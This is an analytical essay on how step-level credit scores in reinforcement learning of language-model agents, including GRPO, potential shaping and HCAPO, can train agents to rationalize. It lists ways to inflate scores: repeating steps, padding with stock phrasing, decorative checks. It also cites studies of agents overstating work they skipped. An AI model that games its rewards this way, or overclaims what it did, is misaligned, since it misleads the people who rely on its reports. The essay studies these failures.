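# Hindsight contribution scores for agent steps and the incentive to rationalize

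## How agents are trained and why their steps are scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes a search query, a command or a piece of reasoning, reads what comes back, and repeats this until it gives a final result. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The score usually covers only the final result. An agent may take fifty actions and then receive a single 1 or 0, which leaves its developers with the credit assignment problem of working out which actions mattered.

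Newer training methods address the problem by giving each step a credit score, meant to measure how much it contributed to the outcome. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 such methods that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026. If the scores are right, the agent learns faster and wastes less effort. But training makes an agent do more of whatever scores well, so if a step can score well by looking useful, the agent may learn to produce steps that look useful. How serious this risk is depends on how each score works.

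### Learning from one grade

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A step is one action with its text, such as a search, a tool call or a passage of reasoning. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every step and observation and the final answer. The outcome reward is the single grade given at the end of the attempt.

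The policy learns through an update called the policy gradient. For any action the policy took, it is possible to compute the direction in which to nudge the model's weights so that the action becomes more probable. The update moves the weights in that direction by an amount that depends on how good the action was. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes it in this form:

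change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here π is the probability the policy assigned to the action, the state is all the information the agent had when it acted, and Ψ is a score for how good the action was. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. Credit assignment is the problem of choosing Ψ.

The simplest choice is the outcome reward itself. This works, but it is very noisy. With grades of 1 and 0, training pushes up the probability of every action in a successful run, including unhelpful ones, and failed runs have no effect. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would typically get, so that actions are pushed up when the result is above the baseline and down when it is below. This leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken,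 because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so pushing them all up by the same amount has no effect.

Better still is to use the advantage, which is how much better an action does, on average, than what the policy would have done from the same point. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, build it from two averages. V(s) is the average return from state s when the policy carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a and then carries on as usual:

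A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

When the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, both averages are probabilities of success, so a step's advantage is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent has to answer a factual question. It looks up the fact in a database, then runs a web search that returns the same fact. Finally, it performs a "check", never uses the result, and writes that the check confirms the answer.

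The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 if it does neither the lookup nor the search, and with probability 0.9 if it does either one or both. The check changes nothing. Before the first step the policy succeeds with probability 0.45. It chooses the lookup with probability 0.25, and if it begins in some other way it succeeds with probability 0.3. (These figures fit together: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. The 0.3 is higher than 0.2 because some of the runs that begin otherwise still include the lookup or the search.)

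The lookup raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.9, so its advantage is 0.45. The search and the check both have an advantage of zero, but only the check is useless in any order. If the agent had begun with the search, the search's advantage would have been 0.45 and the lookup's would have been zero.

### GRPO: the same number for every step

Computing advantages takes an estimate of V at every point along the way. The older standard algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets it from a second model, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to save that expense, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) it is fast becoming the standard for training agents. GRPO works as follows:

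1. The policy attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*).
2. A grader gives each attempt its outcome reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and in the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token of an attempt receives the resulting number as its advantage.

Suppose the agent in the example makes 20 attempts and 9 succeed. The average is 0.45, so each successful attempt gets +0.55 and each failed one −0.45. (Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into about +1.11 and −0.90. The simpler figures are easier to follow.)

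| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | True advantage | GRPO, if the run succeeds | GRPO, if the run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| Web search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| "Check" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.55 | −0.45 |

The useless check gets as much credit as the lookup that found the answer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit when the reward comes only at the end. The reward still to come is the same final grade at every step, and GRPO computes its baseline once for the whole group, so a step's credit doesn't depend on its position in the run. Nobody seems to dispute this result. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit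 Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO can reinforce mistakes in runs that succeed and punish real progress in runs that fail.

On average, plain GRPO neither encourages nor discourages a useless step. Runs that reach the point just before the check succeed 90% of the time whatever the agent does next, so GRPO gives the check +0.45 on average (0.9 × 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.45). It also gives +0.45 on average to skipping the check and answering. Because the two options compete for the same probability, these pushes cancel out. Both are positive because the baseline is the chance of success at the start of the task, 0.45, and by now that chance is 0.9. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list this misplaced baseline as one of GRPO's two weaknesses for agents, along with its failure to distinguish one step from another. The misplaced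 baseline makes each advantage estimate wrong but leaves the average update right, at least in the plain version of the algorithm.

However, the cancellation happens only across many runs, and a real training step uses few. *SALT* (2025), a method that compares steps shared between runs, gives an example from a simulated household. An agent opened a fridge and then went to a countertop, in a run that later failed. GRPO gave the move an advantage of −1.854, a heavy penalty for a harmless move, because of something that happened later. The same move also appeared in successful runs, and averaging across runs changed its advantage to 0.138.

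Longer trajectories make the noise worse. Zhang puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, often with 100,000 tokens or more, and estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times lower in a 100-turn task than in a one-turn task. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained this way began repeating themselves, apparently because the updates were too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

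Useless steps also survive because outcome rewards do not penalize wasted effort, and more data would not change this. The true advantage of the check is zero, so even a perfect estimate would not train the policy to drop it. If the model already has a habit of checking things for show, training on outcomes alone will on average leave that habit unchanged.

### How common are useless steps?

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied 221 trajectories from two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need tools. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work) examined every tool call and marked those the agent could have deleted or merged with a neighbouring call. It found at least one such call in 82.8% of the trajectories and counted 68.0% of all calls as removable. One of its categories, over-verification, covers agents that keep confirming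 a fact when they already have enough to finish, which is close to the check in the example. *BranPO* (2026) describes the same habit in search agents that keep searching after they have enough evidence.

The 68% figure is based on a language model's judgments, and it includes failed runs, some of which ended in long loops of the same call. Ye and colleagues compared the judge with a mechanical test for near-duplicate calls, and the judge marked 99.8% of the duplicates as removable. But duplicates are the easiest kind of waste to spot, so this is weak evidence that the judge correctly identifies unnecessary checks.

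The results from training the models with a penalty for each call seem more convincing. The 9-billion-parameter model went from 8.26 calls per question to 3.42 when users asked it for low effort, with no loss of success on GAIA, though it lost some accuracy on four other question-answering benchmarks. So a good share of the calls were unnecessary. None of this shows that outcome-only training caused them, and Ye and colleagues cite work that finds models tend to call tools too often before any agent training begins.

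### The families of step score

Executed replay is the direct way to find out what a step was worth. It restores the situation before the step, takes a different action, and runs the task to its end. Jung and colleagues do something similar. A judge picks a stretch of a successful run that may have been decisive, and the policy makes several fresh attempts from just before it and several from just after. The difference in success rate is the estimated advantage of the stretch. For the lookup in the example, about 45% of the attempts from before it would succeed, and about 90% from after it.

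This is expensive, since each estimate takes many complete runs and an environment that can return to an earlier state. Jung and colleagues test only one stretch of a run for that reason. Most step scores are attempts to get similar information for less:

- A hindsight score looks at how the outcome, once known, changes the probability or the assessment of the step.
- A judge-based score is the grade that an LLM judge gives the step, often after reading the whole trajectory and the correct answer.
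- An answer-probability gain is the rise in the model's own probability of the correct answer after the step.
- A counterfactual score is the difference in outcome when the step is removed or replaced.
- A Shapley value is the step's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the steps could have joined the run.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already included a variant in which a separate model graded every step of a solution. Newer methods differ mainly in where the grade comes from, which determines whether a policy can manipulate it. A credit score is manipulable if a policy can raise it without making success more likely. For each scheme, we can ask whether the check would earn any credit for claiming to confirm the answer, and whether adding the score to the outcome reward changes what the agent is trained to achieve.

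### Three meanings of "rationalizing"

People who worry that step scores will teach agents to rationalize may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An agent may take a decorative step, one that appears useful but has little causal effect on the final answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a study of written reasoning rather than tool use. They slightly changed the numbers in a reasoning step and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. If the average change was 0.005 or less, they treated the step as decorative. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps of one large model, Kimi-K2.6, were decorative by this measure, as were nearly 60% of those of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. A decorative step isn't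 necessarily dishonest, since the model may simply have done the work already.

An agent may also overstate how useful a step was, whether or not the step helped. The closest measurement concerns work that agents skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

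Post-hoc justification is reasoning a model produces to support an answer or action it has already chosen. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models relied on hints planted in the question without mentioning them, or committed to an answer before they finished reasoning. Reasoning can be post-hoc even if every line is true and the answer is right.

In the worked example, the web search is decorative because the lookup had already found the fact, but the agent says nothing false about the search. The check is also decorative, and the agent's text overstates it. The check may also be post-hoc justification, if the agent had settled on its answer before writing the check. The unused result suggests this, but an agent that lost track of the result would leave the same trajectory.

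## When a step score changes what training rewards

Suppose a training method puts a credit score c in the place of Ψ in the policy-gradient update. Averaged over many visits to the same state s, the update becomes

average update at s = Σₐ π(a | s) × E[c | s, a] × ∇ log π(a | s)

where E[c | s, a] is the average score of action a when the agent takes it in state s. On average, nothing else about the score matters. If E[c | s, a] equals the true advantage A(s, a), the score is unbiased and training still aims only at successful runs. If it equals A(s, a) plus an extra amount that differs from action to action, training also pushes the policy towards whatever earns the extra amount. That is a second goal, and steps that only look useful may serve it.

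Testing a score therefore means comparing what a useless step earns on average with what the agent's other options earn at the same point. The size of the score alone is not very informative. Under plain GRPO, the useless check in the worked example and skipping it both earned +0.45 on average, so training favored neither.

The order of the scores is also a poor guide to what training rewards. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, an audit of step scores in a simulated household, points out that adding a number that depends only on the history can preserve the expected update while changing how the steps rank. If a method added 1 to every score at the third step of every run, the check would outrank the lookup, but the expected update would stay the same. A method can also rank the steps sensibly and still train the agent to check, as when it gives the lookup 0.45, the check 0.09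 and answering straight away 0.

Noise is a separate problem from bias. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats each step's credit as a noisy estimate of its true advantage, and reduces its influence in states where results vary mostly because of what happens later. It scales the credit of every action in a given state by the same coefficient, so a useless step whose credit averaged zero still averages zero. Such methods can make training steadier, but they can't correct a score that favours the wrong action on average.

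### Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting a baseline b(s) that is the same for every action passes the test, for the reason already given. In symbols, since π × ∇ log π is just ∇π, the baseline contributes

Σₐ π(a | s) × b(s) × ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

A baseline can even use information from after the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers, plays badly, and wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes, but a baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would avoid this. The baseline is valid because Alice's play had no effect on Megan's skill. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the update stays unbiased if the later information is independent of the action, given the state.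 *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar condition for teams of agents.

For a language-model agent, the condition is hard to meet because most of what comes later in a transcript depends on what the agent wrote earlier. Suppose the baseline is a prediction of success from the whole finished transcript. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fills its transcript with doubts might get a prediction of 0.5. It would then beat its baseline by 0.4 on average, so training would teach it to sound hopeless. Mesnard and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the baseline by the action's original probability divided by its probability given the later information. This removes the bias but can add noise.

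### Paying for progress

Many step scores are meant to reward progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing the best policy. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. It might be an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

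F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 in text generation. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a run of N steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the first and last. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, but the agent can influence the final potential through where it ends up, so a scheme for runs that end has to set the final potential to zero. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) credit this fix to Grzes (2017) in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*.

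Forbes and colleagues also retell two old failures. A football robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving towards a goal rode in small circles, collecting reward on every approach and losing nothing on every retreat. Under a potential, riding away would have cost exactly what riding back earned. The 1999 paper traces such bugs to rewards that are not differences of a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies, unless one assumes more about the task. (The converse leaves aside changes like doubling every reward, which are obviously harmless.)

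The guarantee doesn't require the potential to be accurate. Suppose an LLM judge supplies Φ by estimating the chance of success after each step, and the check's confident wording raises its estimate from 0.9 to 0.99. The check earns 0.09, but when the run ends and the potential drops to zero, the last step earns −0.99 instead of the −0.9 it would have earned without the check, which cancels the gain. The guarantee also holds when the judge reads the whole transcript so far, since *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the result to potentials that depend on the full history of states.

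In practice, developers can lose the guarantee in several ways. If they leave out the final negative reward term, the agent keeps its 0.09. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theory assumes a fixed potential, while current systems keep revising theirs during training. That seems manageable if developers score each whole run with a single version of the potential, because the terms still cancel within the run.

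Normalization looks more dangerous because it makes the total reward depend on the number of steps. Subtracting an average from the reward at every step penalizes the agent for each step it takes, or rewards it if the average is negative. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a study of step rewards for mathematical reasoning, a baseline applied at each step made the model favour answers with fewer steps, down to a single step.

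Forbes and colleagues found a way to keep almost any bonus from changing what training rewards. They add the bonus as usual, then subtract the accumulated total at the last step. Their proof needs one assumption, that the bonus is "future-agnostic", meaning a step's bonus doesn't depend on anything the agent does afterwards.

### Splitting the final reward

Another approach adds no reward at all and divides the existing one among the steps. The best-known early version is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, tested on artificial tasks and Atari games. They trained a network to predict the final return from each partial record of a run, and gave each step the change in the prediction. If the predictions are right in the worked example, the lookup gets 0.45, the search and the check get nothing, and a correct final answer gets the remaining 0.1. (These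 add up to 0.55. The other 0.45 is the prediction before the agent did anything, which is the same in every run.)

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any split of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged. Every run keeps the same total, so every policy keeps the same average total. A bad split only makes learning slower.

The guarantee applies to total reward, but the update normally weights each action only by the rewards that come after it. Shen and colleagues justify dropping the earlier rewards on the grounds that they are already fixed when the agent chooses an action, so they act like a baseline and contribute zero on average. This holds for RUDDER, whose predictions use only the record so far, but it may not hold for scores computed after the run ends, because later actions could change the scores of earlier steps.

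The crudest hindsight scheme waits for the run to end and divides the reward equally among the steps. The agent has just done the lookup and has a 0.9 chance of success. If it answers now, a successful run has two steps, each worth 1/2. If it performs the check first, a successful run has three steps, each worth 1/3.

- Answering now earns 1/2 from this point on when the run succeeds, or 0.45 on average.
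- Checking and then answering earns 1/3 + 1/3 when the run succeeds, or 0.60 on average.

The total reward is 1 with or without the check, but the update favours the check. The extra credit comes from the lookup, whose share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the update for the check leaves out that loss because the lookup came earlier. Training therefore encourages the agent to add checks that take credit from its earlier steps. With ten checks, the steps after the lookup hold 11/12 of the reward.

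Counting the earlier shares again would fix the incentive, but every step would then receive the same total, as with plain outcome rewards. The designer needs a split in which later actions can't change the earlier shares. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two ways of measuring contributions that use information from later in the run, but preferred differences between successive predictions. They said they were worried about noise in the other two, but the incentive to dilute seems at least as good a reason for their preference.

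The same gap affects at least one newer method with a proof of safety. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's score for a finished text among its segments by Shapley value, and proves that the best policy stays the same. The shares add up to the original score, so the proof holds for totals. But an early segment's share depends on what the model writes later, and Cao and colleagues train with PPO, which credits an action only with later rewards. The result about totals therefore doesn't show that the update is unbiased. The gap need not ruin training, since their method reached higher reward-model scores than training on the final score alone in all three of their tasks, but none of those tasks involved an agent that could pad a run with extra tool calls.

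### Using only a step's own score

Some methods weight each step by its own score and ignore all later ones, which removes the cancellation that made potentials safe. The flattering check that raised the judge's estimate from 0.9 to 0.99 is now credited with 0.09, because the correction comes at a later step. Answering immediately scores zero on average, because the final grade averages 0.9 and the potential's fall to zero subtracts 0.9, so the policy learns to run the check first.

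Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the shortcut of using only a step's own share is valid if the shares still to come always average zero, whatever the agent has done so far. When the shares are differences in predictions, the predictor must therefore be right on average in every state. An agent breaks this condition if it can write text that makes the predictor too optimistic, and training rewards it for writing that text.

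With the equal split, the shortcut reverses the incentive, even though the scores are the same ones that favoured the check before. The check's own share is worth 0.30 on average and an immediate answer's is worth 0.45, so the policy learns to answer at once. Researchers therefore can't tell from a scoring formula alone what habits it will train. In a survey of credit methods, Zhang asks them to state how credit enters the training: as a reward, as an advantage, as a mask that leaves out some steps, or as a weight on the loss.

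### Weights and bonuses

A bonus is the riskiest way to use a step score. Suppose the agent gets 0.1 for each check that looks careful. If it does the lookup and then makes k checks, its average total is 0.9 + 0.1k. An agent that never finds the fact succeeds only 20% of the time, but with eight checks its average total is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, more than the 0.9 of an agent that does the lookup and answers without checking. The best policy under this reward is to do the lookup and then keep checking until the steps run out.

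A weight multiplies the advantage of the whole run. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes a scheme in which the weight is larger when the next state is more pivotal among the transitions in the current batch of runs. The weight is always positive, so multiplying by it preserves the sign of the run's advantage. But the scheme then shifts all the step advantages to a mean of zero, which could flip the sign of some small ones.

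Weights are safer than bonuses because no amount of checking can turn a failed run into a good one, but they aren't neutral. The table shows how much more the average update favours the check over answering at once when the check has a weight of 1.5 and answering has a weight of 1. GRPO's baseline is 0.45, as before, and a correct baseline is the true chance of success at that point.

| How the score enters | Agent has the fact (success 0.9) | Agent lacks the fact (success 0.2) |
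|---|---|---|
| No step score, GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of 1.5 on the GRPO advantage | +0.225 | −0.125 |
| Weight of 1.5 with a correct baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of 1.5 in successful runs only, correct baseline | +0.045 | +0.08 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

GRPO's misplaced baseline was harmless on average while every step had the same weight, but it matters once the weights differ. An agent that already has the fact scores well above the group's average, so checking and answering both have a positive average advantage, and the check's larger weight makes checking more likely at the expense of answering. An agent without the fact scores below average, so the same weight discourages the check. The policy would learn to check for show when it already has the fact.

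A correct baseline removes the effect, because 1.5 times zero is zero. The baseline stops working if the weight depends on the outcome, as in the fourth row, where the check's successes get more weight than its failures. Hindsight scores are especially prone to this problem, since whatever produces the score may have access to the run's outcome.

Limiting the size of a bonus helps with the worst cases. In their second method, Li and colleagues let the agents in a team rate themselves and each other, but the ratings can move a reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one. In a failed run, a higher rating brings more blame, which gives an agent some reason not to praise itself when it is likely to be wrong. But in a correct run, a flattering rating still raises an agent's reward.

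*Stop Summation* values a state by its lowest future step reward instead of the sum of future step rewards. Another well-scored check then adds nothing, because an extra step can't raise the minimum. An extra step can lower it, though, so the rule may favour short runs. The rule also lacks the guarantee that comes with potentials.

### Ways to raise a score without helping

The algebra shows where a scheme could go wrong. Whether a policy can exploit the weakness depends on what it can write and do. Six manipulations are worth trying on every scheme:

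- **Repeating.** The agent does a well-scored step again. This works best when scores add up. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps to "farm" partial credit, and uses a penalty of 0.3 for going in loops. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also found rewards rising with repetition while accuracy fell.
- **Splitting.** The agent breaks one piece of work into several steps, such as a database lookup in five small queries, so that each can earn something. If the scheme charges for every step, the profitable move is to merge them.
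- **Echoing the goal.** The agent restates the task in the step ("to answer the user's question, it is essential to confirm this date"), which makes the step look relevant to anyone grading it.
- **Writing predictable text.** The agent uses stock phrases that a language model finds likely. This matters where the score comes from the probability of the step's own words.
- **Stating the answer early.** The agent writes its guess into a step before it has evidence. Any score that later measures how probable that answer has become will find it already in the transcript.
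- **Removing alternatives.** The agent arranges things so that the run fails without the step. It might save the result of the lookup only inside the output of the check, so that deleting the check also deletes the fact.

Some of these moves can also be useful. Restating the goal may help an agent stay on task through fifty steps, and repeating a search may make sense when the search engine is unreliable. In those cases the step has a real advantage, and an unbiased score would reward it too.

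## Scoring a step by how likely it looks once the outcome is known

A hindsight score compares how likely a step was before the outcome was known with how likely it looks given that the run succeeded. If success makes the step look more likely, the step probably helped. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues worked out the theory in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) for conventional reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses from a short list of actions. An exact hindsight score gives a useless step no credit, but the versions for language agents only approximate it, and one popular approximation scores steps higher for being predictable.

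### The exact ratio

The prior is the policy's own probability for the action, π(a | s). The hindsight probability h(a | s, success) is the share of successful runs through s in which the agent took a. Bayes' rule connects them:

h(a | s, success) = π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Dividing both sides by the prior gives the hindsight ratio:

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

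The ratio is therefore the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Suppose the agent in the worked example makes 400 attempts. It begins with the lookup in 100 and succeeds in 90 of those. It begins some other way in the remaining 300 and succeeds in 90 of those. Half of the 180 successes began with the lookup, so the lookup's hindsight probability is 0.5. Its prior probability was 0.25, so its ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, which matches 0.9 / 0.45.

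Suppose that after the lookup the policy runs the web search with probability 0.6 and later performs the check with probability 0.9. Neither step affects the chance of success, so successful runs contain them as often as other runs do. Their hindsight probabilities therefore equal their priors, 0.6 and 0.9, and both ratios are 1.

A step's advantage is its ratio minus 1, multiplied by the chance of success before the step. The lookup gets 0.45 × (2 − 1) = 0.45, and the search and the check each get 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0. An agent can't manipulate this score, because the ratio rises only if the step makes success more likely. Performing the check more often, or wording it more confidently, raises both its prior and hindsight probabilities, so its ratio stays at 1.

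Hindsight can use data more efficiently than ordinary methods, which learn about an action only from runs that contain it. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the value of an action equals the average reward over all runs from the state, with each reward weighted by the action's hindsight ratio. A run that began with a different action can therefore still improve the estimate for the lookup.

This method requires an estimate of h. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the state and the outcome, which action the agent had taken. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that inaccurate models of this kind may be the main obstacle to wider use. The correct hindsight probabilities depend on the policy, so they change during training. One remedy in the paper is to have the model learn only a correction to the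 policy's own probabilities. If the model makes no correction, the ratio is 1 and the step gets no credit.

A second version uses only the total return and gives the action taken a credit of (1 − π/h) × return. A successful lookup gets 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the average over all lookups, including failed ones, is 0.45. The proof assumes that every return the policy could get is also possible after the action being scored. An action that can never succeed violates this assumption. All its returns are zero, so the formula gives it zero credit, although its true advantage at the start of the example would be −0.45.

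### What to count as the outcome

The ratio depends on what "the outcome" means. Harutyunyan and colleagues' main version conditions on a future state instead of on the reward. In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues showed that this can produce what they call spurious contributions. A detailed state often reveals which actions led to it. Every past action then looks essential for reaching that exact state, even if a slightly different state would have earned the same reward.

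The problem is severe for a language agent because the finished transcript contains every step the agent took. A model given the whole transcript therefore assigns h = 1 to each step. The ratios become 1/0.25 = 4 for the lookup, 1/0.6 = 1.67 for the search and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for the check, so the check now appears to have helped.

Under the original theorem, the error cancels over many runs. The check gets a ratio of 1.11 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, so the average is 1. But hindsight no longer helps. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method reduces to the plain outcome-reward update and is just as noisy.

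Their remedy, COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), conditions on the reward, or on a description of whatever produced the reward. The estimate stays unbiased if this information is enough to predict the reward, and in a simplified setting they prove that any extra detail can only add noise. In their key-to-door task, an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that gives the reward. As the distance between key and door grew, COCOA kept performing well, while the state-based method got worse.

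Ramesh and colleagues found a gap in COCOA, which reweights later rewards by hindsight but credits an immediate reward to the latest action in the ordinary way. They built a 50-step task in which the first action determines the last reward and every reward in between is random. COCOA learned much more slowly than their corrected method, R-HCA, which reweights the immediate reward too, even when both methods had perfect hindsight probabilities. The correction matters less for an agent that receives a single grade at the end, since only its last step has an immediate reward. For such an agent, the lesson from COCOA is to condition the hindsight probabilities on the grade and not on the transcript.

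### HCAPO: asking the policy itself

Training a separate hindsight model is awkward when an action can be any text. Tan and colleagues use the policy instead. Their method, HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), tells the model how the run ended and measures how probable it then finds each step, much as some LLM judges grade steps with the correct answer in hand. It works as follows:

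1. The policy attempts a task several times (eight in the household and shopping experiments), and a program grades each run 10 for success or 0 for failure.
2. For each step, HCAPO builds a prompt with the situation before the step and the successful outcome. The model writes nothing new. HCAPO reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the step it already wrote.
3. It averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, divides by a temperature of 5, and takes the exponential. This is the step's hindsight score.
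4. It divides the score by the average score of all steps in the same run, and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. It multiplies this weight by the final reward, after discounting the reward by 5% for each step that remained.
6. It subtracts the group's average from the product and divides by the group's standard deviation. In successful runs it replaces any negative result with zero.
7. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

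In symbols, for step t of a run with T steps and reward R:

ρ = clip(score / run's average score, 0.8, 1.2)

Q = ρ × 0.95^(T − t) × R

advantage = GRPO advantage + (Q − average Q) / (standard deviation of Q)

HCAPO departs from the theory in its fourth step. The hindsight ratio should divide by the step's own prior, but HCAPO divides by the run's average. Tan and colleagues argue that this average can stand in for the prior because an action's prior equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. That identity is correct, but HCAPO averages over different actions in a single run with a single outcome. The average for the lookup, the search and the check therefore does not estimate how likely the check was beforehand.

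The policy can compute the prior probability of the text it wrote with a single extra pass that leaves the outcome out of the prompt. Tan and colleagues call this prior intractable because there are so many possible texts. Adding up the probabilities of every way to phrase a search would be hard, but scoring one text doesn't require it.

HCAPO also departs from the original theorem in a smaller way. The theorem averages the weighted reward over all runs from a state, whatever they did first. HCAPO applies the weight only to the step the run took, which counts a helpful step's effect twice. Even with exact ratios, the lookup would get 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0.9. This exaggerates useful steps but wouldn't reward useless ones, since running the check and skipping it would still get the same score.

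### Why a predictable check scores highest

If we treat each step in the example as a single token and leave out the final answer, the average hindsight probability is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.667.

| Step | Prior | Hindsight probability | True ratio | Divided by the run's average | Same, with a temperature of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Web search | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
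| "Check" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.07 |

Dividing by the average reverses the order. The lookup gets the lowest score, even though it found the answer, because it was an unusual move. The check gets the highest because the model nearly always does it.

Averaging over tokens also lets an agent raise a step's score by adding predictable text. Suppose a search query has five tokens, each with probability 0.3, so its score before the temperature is applied is 0.3. If the agent puts twenty tokens of stock phrasing around the query, each with probability 0.95, the score rises to 0.75, even though the search is the same.

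Several parts of HCAPO soften this. The temperature narrows the gap between the lookup and the check from 0.60 to 0.12, and clipping limits it. The weight multiplies the final reward, so predictable text earns nothing in a failed run. The GRPO term still favours successful runs as a whole. Because negative corrections become zero in successful runs, a surprising but useful step like the lookup never gets less credit there than it would under plain GRPO.

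The discount also helps, since it lowers the score by 5% for an extra step. Whether that is enough depends on how predictable the answer is when the agent already has the fact and could answer at once instead of checking. If the answer has a hindsight probability of 0.6, the check gets a weight of 1.07 and a discount of 0.95, for a product of 1.02. Answering at once gets 1.01, so the agent has hardly any incentive either way. If the answer is harder to predict, at 0.4, checking gets 1.04 and answering gets 0.96. If it is easier, at 0.8, checking gets 1.00 and answering gets 1.05. An agent under HCAPO thus has the most reason to stall when its answer would contain surprising words, such as an unusual name or an exact figure.

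The sixth step can magnify these differences, even though they are small next to a reward of 10. When a group contains both successes and failures, the gap between 10 and 0 dominates the standard deviation, and the hindsight weights make little difference. When every run succeeds, the GRPO term is zero, and the remaining variation comes only from the discount and the hindsight weights. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this variation to a standard deviation of 1, so the temperature does little to limit the weights' effect. On tasks the agent has already mastered, HCAPO therefore trains it only on how predictable its steps are and how close they are to the end of the run.

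### What HCAPO achieved

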